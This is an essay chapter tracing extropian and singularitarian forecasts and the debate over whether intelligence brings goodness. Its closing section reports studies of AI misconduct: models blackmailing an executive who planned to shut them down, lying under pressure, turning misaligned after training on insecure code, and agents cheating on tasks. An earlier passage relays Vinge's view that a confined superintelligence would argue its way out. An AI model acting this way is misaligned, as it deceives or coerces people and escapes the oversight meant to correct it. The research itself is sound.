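The extropians expected intelligence to grow without limit and spread through the universe, but they did not want to join a planetary mind. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California, and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy* dates their Extropy Institute to 1990 and its email list to 1991. The Observer (1995) described a "loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who rejected gloomy talk about finite resources and the heat death of the universe. The movement was small but influential. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, its prominent members included the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the three most likely candidates for Bitcoin's unknown inventor.

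### From expansion to progress

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), a document that More kept revising, set out the attitudes extropians shared as five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which mostly meant free markets. More defined extropy, the opposite of entropy, as "a measure of" intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things. These have no common unit and can't be added together, so More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, told readers to take the word "only as a metaphor". Teilhard never conceded that the noosphere's rising temperature was only a metaphor.

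In version 3.0, More (1998) replaced "boundless expansion" with "perpetual progress", which he put first among seven principles. More (2000) explained in an email that the old name had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake" and made them think of paving over the universe. He denied that the new name meant the opposite, and the text supports this. The old and new versions both end their summary of the principle with "expanding into the universe and advancing without end", a phrase he removed only in 2003. Other wording changed gradually.

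| | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan to aim for | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |
| Life leaving the Earth | the future "will bring" it | "we expect" it | it is "likely" |
| Coming changes | "we can use" them to expand our opportunities | they "will" expand our opportunities | they "will" expand our opportunities |

The wording becomes more cautious in the first two rows but less cautious in the third. In the 1996 wording, people had to make good use of the changes, whereas from 1998 the changes themselves would transform "our lives for the better".

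That promise is hard to reconcile with More's general position. He distinguished optimism, which makes people act, from faith that God, the state or some other outside force will solve their problems. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) wrote that transhumanism, the wider movement to improve human beings through technology, "does not entail any belief in the inevitability of progress". He admitted that some transhumanists were tempted by graphs of accelerating technology toward an "iron logic of progress", but thought that none of them believed progress was inevitable. It would therefore be unfair to score the extropians as a group for predicting that progress was certain. Most of the principles are also values, which cannot be scored as forecasts.

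The 1996 version makes one political forecast, that societies were evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy toward a "polycentric system" of power shared among autonomous agents. More gave no date for this and cut the sentence in 1998. Some countries have since moved away from democracy, but toward autocracy rather than a polycentric system.

### Coasting to immortality

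Individual writers in and around the movement were bolder. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American who taught in New York in the 1960s, renamed himself FM-2030. *His Name Is FM-2030*, in Miami New Times, reported that the number reflected his belief that technology would keep people alive forever by about that year.

In *Up-Wingers* (1973) he proposed replacing left and right with a division between people who look up to the future and people who look down to the past. According to SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020), he expected that in the twenty-first century people would check in and out of temporary communities instead of living in families, children would belong to everyone, and humanity would settle space. Almost none of this has happened. Admirers credit him with predicting in-vitro fertilisation in 1977, but he deserves little credit for this because scientists had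 already fertilised a human egg in a dish in 1969. He did better in 1980, when he forecast remote shopping and medical consultations.

His dated forecast came in a 1989 television interview with Larry King, quoted in *Are You A Transhuman* (Danaylov 2012). He said that anyone alive in 2010 would have "a very good chance" of being alive in 2030, and that anyone alive in 2030 would have an excellent chance to "coast to immortality". The first half is nearly worthless as a prediction. About 7 billion people were alive in 2010, and fewer than 1.2 billion people of any age will have died in the following twenty years, so more than four in five would survive without any new medicine.

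The second half is a real forecast, with just over three years left to come true. To coast, a person would need medicine to add at least one year of remaining life for every year that passes. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 75 years in 1989 to 79 in 2024, or roughly six weeks per year. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. The forecast could still come true, but only with a sudden breakthrough.

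FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, aged 69. His body is in liquid nitrogen at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, where, according to SCENARIO Magazine, he is due to be woken in 2030. Many extropians also arranged to be frozen, a practice called *cryonics*, in the hope that later doctors could cure their disease and repair the damage from freezing. No one has revived a whole mammal from the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but in 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota rewarmed rat kidneys after up to 100 days in deep cold and transplanted them into rats, which survived. Cryonicists seldom promise a date, so there is usually no forecast to check. Their usual argument, that a frozen person has nothing to lose, may be a reason to sign up but isn't evidence that cryonics will work.

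### Dates for a machine nobody has built

The extropians' hopes of reviving frozen bodies rested largely on the ideas of the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) told a life-extension festival that a future technology seemed "clearly able" to let people live indefinitely in perfect health. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described *assemblers*, tiny machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Assemblers could make more assemblers, and machines small enough to enter a cell and repair it. Drexler's best evidence was that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins.

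In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five experts, including Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, when various steps would happen.

| Step | Range of the five dates | Drexler's date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial product | 2000 to 2015 | 2015 | Depends on the definition |
| Molecular assembler | 2000 to 2025 | 2015 | Not built, and all five dates have passed |
| Cell repair | 2010 to 2050 | 2018 | Not built |

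The first row is ambiguous because scientists were using "nanotechnology" for two different fields, as Keiper (2003) explains in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*. One makes useful materials out of very small particles, and by the early 2000s shops were selling sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers that contained them. The earliest dates were right if the word means this field. The other field is Drexler's, and it has no product. The American government began a research programme worth billions of dollars in 2001. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalled that the programme had seemed from a distance to be pursuing his vision, until a closer look "showed a different reality".

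Smalley had given the earliest date for an assembler, 2000, though he may have had something more modest in mind than Drexler did. By 2001 he was arguing that Drexler's version was physically impossible because its "fingers" would be made of atoms, which would make them too fat to fit around a single reaction and too sticky to release the atom they were holding. Drexler answered that ribosomes assemble molecules without fingers. This reply refutes the claim that no molecular assembly can work, but ribosomes only build proteins, in water, from a small set of amino acids. They are not evidence that Drexler's machines, which were meant to make almost anything, are possible.

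### A universe that has to collapse

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that intelligent life will spread through the whole universe and, in its last moments, become an all-knowing mind that brings back all the dead, including those who were never frozen, by simulating them. According to Publishers Weekly, he borrowed the name of this final state, the Omega Point, from Teilhard. Unlike Teilhard, Tipler listed measurements that could prove him wrong. He had already presented the theory as falsifiable in a 1989 paper, *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, which made four predictions. The book makes six.

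Tipler began by defining life as information processing. Life lasts forever, on this definition, if it processes an infinite amount of information before time ends. Storing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature, so the total that life can process depends on

∫ (P / T) dt

where P is the power available, T is the temperature and t is time. Life is immortal only if this sum is infinite.

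In a universe that expands forever, each thought takes less energy as the temperature falls. But Tipler held that expansion would eventually prevent the parts of a civilisation from signalling to each other, or from building the ever larger memories they would need to avoid repeating the same thoughts. He therefore needed a *closed* universe, one that stops expanding and falls back together. It would grow hotter as it shrank, so each thought would take more energy. But if it shrank faster in one direction than in the others, it would also be hotter in that direction, and life could run on the difference in temperature as a steam engine does. The supply of energy would rise without limit. If the first thought took one second and each later thought took half as long as the one before, infinitely many thoughts would fit into two seconds. In the same way, the universe's inhabitants could have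 an unlimited amount of experience before it ended at a definite time.

They would also have to stay in contact with one another. By Tipler's calculation, the universe must shrink by a factor of about 70 in one direction for light to go round it once that way. It would have to do this in one direction after another, infinitely many times. That is extremely unlikely unless the collapse is steered, so life would have to occupy the entire universe and control its collapse. "Mere survival dictates expansion," he wrote, which goes well beyond anything in More's principle of boundless expansion.

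Four of Tipler's predictions allow a clear comparison with later measurements. Particle physicists give masses in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV. The Hubble constant is the universe's present rate of expansion, in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

| Tipler's prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The universe is closed and will collapse | Its expansion is accelerating |
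| Higgs boson: 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |
| Top quark: 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Hubble constant: at most 45 | About 67 to 73 |

Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was a modest success. Earlier searches had ruled out masses below about 90 GeV, and Tipler wrote that indirect evidence ruled out anything above 200 GeV. His range covered about a third of the remaining masses, so a random guess of the same width would have been right about one time in three.

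Tipler derived the mass of the Higgs boson from what life would need to survive the collapse of the universe, about a billion billion years from now. Molecules would break up in the heat, so life would first have to move its information into waves that filled the universe, which would require slowing the collapse. Tipler thought the Higgs field would make this possible, and that life's chances were best if the Higgs boson was as heavy as the accepted theory allowed. Philosophers of biology try to avoid this kind of backward explanation, but Tipler defended it. He argued that the equations of physics run equally well forward and backward in time, so "it is just as legitimate to think of the future determining the past". That reasoning holds when the final state is known, but Tipler only assumed that life would survive to reach it.

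The collapse was in doubt from the start. In October 1994, the review in Science Musings pointed out that there was no convincing evidence for it. In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, because the expansion of the universe had sped up. If whatever drives this acceleration stays constant, the universe will not collapse. Recent surveys have found hints that it may be weakening, so a collapse in the very distant future is still possible, though no measurement shows that one will happen.

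The mass of the Higgs boson left no such room. The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) noted that the mass was turning out to be about 125 GeV and that the theory was about to "fail spectacularly", some months before physicists announced the discovery in July 2012. Tipler's error was 95 GeV, nearly five times the margin he had allowed.

Tipler kept the theory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He thinks physics proves Christianity* (2007) describes a later book in which people would learn to convert matter completely into energy, which would cancel the universe's acceleration and help bring on the contraction. In an interview with Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he conceded that "most of my predictions were wrong" and called his assumption that the universe would accelerate during its contraction the worst mistake of his life. Yet he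 now claims more for the theory than he did in 1994. Then he only explored what would follow if life survived, but he told Horgan that he can prove it will.

The proof starts from the premise that black holes slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, it would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must end before any black hole can finish evaporating. If some regions could not signal to each other, disorder would have to fall at the end. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be no such regions. Only intelligent life can remove them, so it must survive.

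The weak step concerns information. Most physicists who work on the problem now think that the information escapes in the radiation as the black hole shrinks, and Stephen Hawking, who first raised the difficulty, accepted this in 2004. In that case black holes can evaporate completely and the universe does not have to end. The cosmologist George Ellis called the 1994 book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. That seems unfair to a theory that made a testable prediction of a particle's mass, although the label fits better now that the theory has persisted after failing its own tests.

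None of the tests concerned benevolence. Tipler told Horgan that he does not fear that AI will exterminate us, because superhuman machines will know that they can resurrect us, and anyone who can resurrect a victim is "morally obligated to do so". Even if the machines have that obligation, no law of physics ensures that they will meet it. His forecast of human-level AI by 2030, which he says he shared with Ray Kurzweil, looks far better than his cosmology.

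### Moravec's two timetables

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) was on More's reading list, also thought that huge simulations might one day bring back the dead. His shorter-term forecasts, about the price of computing, were the most accurate of any from this circle.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. In his late-1990s version, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which gives 75 trillion instructions a second, or roughly 100 trillion. In 1988 his estimate had been 10 trillion, and he predicted that a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer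 by 2030.

Both dates were too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that did about 10 trillion calculations a second and cost about 5 million dollars. In 2020 Sony began selling a games console with the same speed for 499 dollars. These calculations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the several years by which the hardware beat his dates.

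His timetable for robots has been much less accurate. *Robot* (1999) forecast four generations of general-purpose machines, each with about thirty times the computing power of the one before.

| Due | Comparable animal | New ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Does varied chores in ordinary buildings | Missed |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learns on the job | Missed outside laboratories |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a model of the world | Not yet due |
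| 2040 | Human | Reasons | Computers reason already, mostly without bodies |

Moravec allowed the first generation 3 billion instructions a second. The best desktop processors of 2010 had well over ten times that, but the typical household robot that year was a disc that vacuumed the floor, so computing power was not the obstacle. He also got the order of advances wrong, since programs that do advanced mathematics arrived before robots that can be trusted to tidy a stranger's kitchen. The mistake is odd because he had seen the reason himself, remarking in *Mind Children* that it is easy to make computers play draughts and hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child.

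The computing dates did well partly because the quantity had a unit and a long record, and because thousands of engineers were paid to improve it every year. They were also hard to get badly wrong. Between the two books Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only

1.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 5 years

No such trend supported the forecasts of an assembler, a cure for ageing or a robot that could cope with any kitchen. Each depended on inventions that nobody had made, so Popper's argument that future discoveries can't be predicted applies fully to them. Extrapolating a steady trend fails once the trend ends, as happened with Adams's steamships, but Moravec's trend lasted long enough for his extrapolation to hold.

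Moravec did not promise that the outcome would be good for people in the ordinary sense. He expected robots to support humanity in comfort for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes, like grown children, while humanity faded away. He found this satisfying because he thought of the robots as our descendants.

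## Singularitarians and the belief that intelligence brings goodness, 1983 to 2026

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, but he was much less content to see humanity fade away. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge had run into this problem in his own fiction, because novelists cannot write convincingly about characters far cleverer than themselves. He joked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for readers to follow the story.

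### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, that computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades and that, if it kept improving, machines would one day match the brain. Soon after someone built a machine as clever as a person, someone would build a cleverer one. Because designing machines is intellectual work, the cleverer machine could design its own successor, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

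Vinge took that last step from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, but in notes written in 1998 he suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

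The abstract of Vinge's paper says that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the text he was more careful and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The second forecast is fairer to score, and it has four years left to run. Machines already outdo people in much of mathematics but not yet in most paid work. Vinge also described what failure would look like, which few forecasters do. If no singularity was coming, hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of new chips. Processor clock speeds did stop rising at about that time, but engineers put more processors on each chip, and computing power per dollar kept growing.

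He also thought that people and computers working together might reach superhuman intelligence before computers did so alone, and he proposed letting mixed teams into chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played in the first such event in 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat the same computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

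Vinge called the singularity inevitable, on one condition. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, because any country or company that held back would lose to one that did not. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that this appeal to competition was new in 1993, and that the 1983 article had relied on technical progress alone. It is a better foundation than a cosmic tendency, since it explains who would do the work and why. But competition does not always win. The technique that produced Dolly the sheep is thirty years old, and no country is known to have cloned a person. That is a weak comparison, because a cloned person offers a government no advantage, whereas a superhuman strategist offers a great one. Vinge himself later became more cautious. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, treated the singularity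 as the likeliest future that did not involve a catastrophe, rather than as a sure thing, and in 2007 he gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

Vinge never promised that the new era would be good. He wrote that it could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction might not be the worst of it, given how people treat animals. He did not expect precautions to work either. Eric Drexler had proposed confining a superhuman machine and examining its answers. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, that person would surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

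Vinge's main hope was that humans might become their own successors, but he doubted this too, because evolution had given people a deadly attitude to competition. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He concluded that the new era would be too strange for the words good and evil. In a later remark in Elon University's database, he called his claim "very narrow": machines as smart as people would lead to smarter ones, and nobody could know what came next. He made no forecast about benevolence, so he gets no score on it.

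### "As fast as possible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager in Chicago, added a moral goal to Vinge's forecast, which had no moral content. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) says he read a paragraph by Vinge in a library book and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he posted the essay "Staring into the Singularity" online. He announced it to the extropians' email list in a message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), that offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

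*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a *singularitarian* as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about. Yudkowsky excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity that would leave the rest of humanity behind. If people believed on moral grounds that the singularity was destined to happen, he asked them to keep quiet about it.

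Over the next quarter century he continued to believe that superhuman machines were possible and would matter more than anything else, but he completely changed his mind about how they would behave.

| Year | Will a superintelligence be ethical? | Will people survive it? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Certainly | Yes, with upgraded minds | Hurry |
| 1998 | Certainly | Perhaps not | Hurry |
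| 2000 | Probably | Unknown | Hurry |
| 2008 | Only if its designers make it so | Only in that case | Solve the design problem first |
| 2025 | Not with present methods | No | Stop |

In 1998 (the second row), Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers", as he called superintelligent minds, would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He reasoned that if a perfectly ethical mind concluded that the atoms had a better use, it would be right. In the *Principles* he called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity" and argued that humanity could accept it as a goal, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. The young Yudkowsky saw more clearly than most of the optimists in this history that even if intelligence does bring goodness, people may not benefit.

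He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, in the form of Drexler's assemblers, to lead to a short war across the whole planet, which he thought only a superintelligence could prevent. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable. He described this as a deadline and "not the most likely date", so it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast. The danger behind the deadline has not appeared, because nobody has built an assembler. He did make a forecast in 2001, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel later brought back to attention, that his institute's AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither his institute's AI nor anyone else's had done so by 2020.

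*The Plan* was more accurate about where AI would first be useful. Yudkowsky called source code "the natural domain of AI" and expected programming tools to fund the rest of the work, and programming did become one of the first large markets for language models. He was wrong to insist that building AI was not a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, since that is roughly how companies built the models of the 2020s. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote before about 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name.

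### The step he rejected

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, the first of a series of posts about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky (2008) explained where the idea came from. When people told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were refusing to face how unfairly intelligence is distributed. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, and he noticed that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that a superintelligence would be "supermoral".

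By 1997 he had turned this into an argument. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another post in the series, lays out its premises as he later remembered them, roughly as follows:

1. Either some things are truly right, or nothing is.
2. If nothing is right, then no choice is worse than any other, so this case can be ignored.
3. If something is right, then there is a reason for it that would compel any mind that understood it.
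4. A superintelligence would understand it, even though humans do not.
5. So a superintelligence would do what is right, and people should build one.

This is a clear statement of the *moral convergence claim*, that sufficiently intelligent minds will arrive at good values without being given them. The second premise looks like a trick, but it is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the chance that something is truly right, and give every outcome a value of 0 if nothing is. Building a superintelligence is then the better choice if

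p × (value of building) > p × (value of not building)

and p cancels out, however small it is. The trouble comes from a second probability that does not appear in the formula. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence would act on what is right, supposing that something is. If it does, the world gains G compared with not building it. If it doesn't, the world loses L. Building is then worth it only if

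q × G > (1 − q) × L, which gives q > L / (L + G)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, q must be above 0.5, and if the loss is nine times the gain, q must be above 0.9. Premises 3 and 4 set q at 1, so Yudkowsky did not have to consider L.

He later rejected premise 3. Read the Sequences' *That Tiny Note of Discord* identifies the flaw as an "unconsidered and unjustified" assumption that a universally compelling argument and a right one are the same thing. Neither implies the other. If some argument really would compel any mind to make as many copies of itself as possible, nobody would call the copying good for that reason alone. And cruelty may be wrong even if no argument would stop every conceivable mind from being cruel.

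He did not find the flaw earlier partly because he had refused to define "intelligence". In Read the Sequences' *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalls refusing because he had seen AI researchers choose a convenient definition and then build something trivial that met it. His refusal was reasonable, but it let the word mean both skill at getting things done and wisdom about what to do.

Yudkowsky's view changed gradually. From about 2000 he wrote about "Friendly AI", which treats kindness as something that engineers must design. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts that by late 2002 he had grasped that a person could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". *Beyond the Reach of God*, from the same series of posts, makes the point with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. If a programmer built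 creatures in the grid that could suffer, the rules would not prevent their suffering. Yudkowsky had not believed in God since childhood, but he had still assumed that the universe would not allow the worst to happen. Teilhard made the same assumption openly when he argued that nothing could prevent the universe from succeeding.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agree. He no longer expected all possible minds to agree, but the plan still works only if enough human beings would.

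The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence, changed its aim as Yudkowsky changed his mind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from the event it had been set up to hasten. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a halt to developing advanced AI, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other people still call themselves singularitarians. The futurist David Wood puts the word on his business card, as he explains in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, but in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on his blog dw2, he warns that even if engineers solve the problem of controlling AI, a handful of people may end up in control of it.

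### The orthogonality thesis

The opposite of the convergence claim is usually called the *orthogonality thesis*, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His standard example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

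The oldest support for the thesis comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who knows there is water in the kitchen will go there only if she is thirsty. On this view, a machine could learn every fact and still have no desire to be kind. Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he added that even if some beliefs do motivate people, a builder could give a machine desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or design a machine that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

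Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, argued in 2013 that any very intelligent machine could answer the question "What plan would produce the most paperclips?", since failing to do so would be a gap in its intelligence. An engineer could then connect that machine to another that carries out whatever plan it gives. The pair would be as intelligent as the first machine and would pursue paperclips.

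Something like this has happened by accident. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that human raters liked, and a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward. The same mistake also kept the model's English fluent, so it still wrote well as it got steadily better at producing what the raters liked least, which was mostly obscene. The researchers didn't notice until they woke up the next morning.

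The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is, and writers on both sides have sometimes forgotten this. In a 2016 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice. He is right that the thesis is not enough to predict a disaster. But it does defeat Yudkowsky's 1997 argument, which depended on intelligence always leading to goodness.

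### Realists, psychopaths and two kinds of intelligence

Some philosophers think the thesis is false. Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong, as there are facts about numbers, and if so, a superintelligence would presumably be good at discovering them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people feel this man is making a mistake rather than expressing an unusual taste. If some preferences are mistakes, a sufficiently rational mind would not have them, and Bostrom's "almost any goal" is too broad.

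But a mind may know the moral facts and ignore them, as people often do. The realist therefore also needs *internalism*, the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved, at least a little, to do it. Michael Smith defended a qualified version in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which holds that such a person is moved unless they are being irrational.

Psychopaths are the obvious test of internalism. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders in 2010 and found that they judged the cases much as healthy people did. An internalist can answer that psychopaths only know what other people *call* wrong, as a colour-blind person can learn that tomatoes are called red. That may well be true, but "understanding" a moral reason then includes caring about it, and nobody knows whether greater intelligence would bring that sort of understanding.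 Bostrom anticipated this answer, allowing that there might be moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, but he replied that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Even an agent that is moved a little by a moral reason may not act on it, because a stronger desire can outweigh it.

In 2021, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more unusual objection, that the case for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The case rests on the orthogonality thesis and on the claim that a superintelligence is likely to escape human control. In their view, orthogonality is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds the means to a given end and never questions the end. But the claim about escaping control assumes *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes asking whether an end is worth pursuing.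 An agent with general intelligence could wonder why it is making paperclips, and an agent with only instrumental intelligence might never become the master strategist that people fear. If Müller and Cannon are right, the case for danger repeats Yudkowsky's 1996 mistake of using one word for both skill and wisdom, although he concluded that machines would be safe.

This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but it is less damaging than it looks. A machine that can question its goals may still keep them, because it has to judge them by some standard, and its only standard may be the goals themselves. Yudkowsky has long used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, however carefully he thought about it. A purely instrumental intelligence can also be dangerous if it is good enough at finding means, such as winning an argument, hiding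 a copy of a program or making money. Müller and Cannon could reply that people sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it, as Yudkowsky gave up the goal of reaching the singularity as fast as possible. But he would presumably say that he had always wanted a good future and had been wrong about how to get it.

### What capable models do

Until recently, the only evidence in this dispute came from human beings, and it is mixed. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported in 2019 that groups of people with higher intelligence scores cooperated much more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The difference was large when cheating brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later, so intelligence seems to have helped people see where their own advantage lay. This gives some support to the young Yudkowsky's point about the chimpanzee. But a prison psychologist who tested the Nazi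 leaders on trial at Nuremberg found that nearly all of them scored above average in intelligence, and some far above.

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to value human happiness by having them recognise it in faces, voices and gestures. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. His 2008 post *Magical Categories* records Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence would hardly be fooled by a picture. Hibbard was right about that, since language models can now discuss ethics fluently and any chatbot can tell a happy person from a drawing of one. But a machine that can make this distinction won't necessarily act on it.

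In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published an experiment in which they put 16 models in charge of email at an imaginary company. Each model could read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the figures are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The results do count against the idea that recognising a moral reason is enough to make a system act on it, although an internalist can reply, as he did about the psychopath, that a language model only knows which acts people call unethical.

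Researchers have also tested directly whether more capable models behave better. In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues measured the honesty of 30 models with a method that separated lies from mistakes. They first asked a model a factual question neutrally and treated the answer as its belief. Then they pressured it to say otherwise, for instance by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide, and checked whether it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models answered factual questions more accurately but were no more honest under pressure.

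Another 2025 paper, *Utility Engineering* by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, found some convergence among AI models. The researchers asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. More capable models made more consistent choices, and their choices were more like those of other capable models, as the convergence claim predicts. But nobody had chosen the values they shared or would defend them. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics have shown that such answers can change with the wording of the question, so the exact exchange rates deserve little trust. The most likely reason for the agreement is that all these models learned from much the same text.

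Training can also change a model's conduct while leaving its abilities mostly intact. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI should enslave humanity. No one has come much closer to demonstrating the orthogonality thesis with a general-purpose system. The result is also hopeful, because the model seems to have learned from human writing that different kinds of bad behaviour belong together, and presumably good behaviour does too. Even Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the damage.

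The newest figures come from the security startup Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two of the strongest models in the world cheat least, which fits the young Yudkowsky's view. But those two are about equally capable on general benchmarks, and one cheats five times as often as the other, so something besides capability must affect how often models cheat. The companies with the best models also spend a great deal on training them to behave, and nobody can separate the effects of training and capability by looking at the finished products. Capable models are also better at noticing that they are being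 tested, so their scores may understate how often they cheat.

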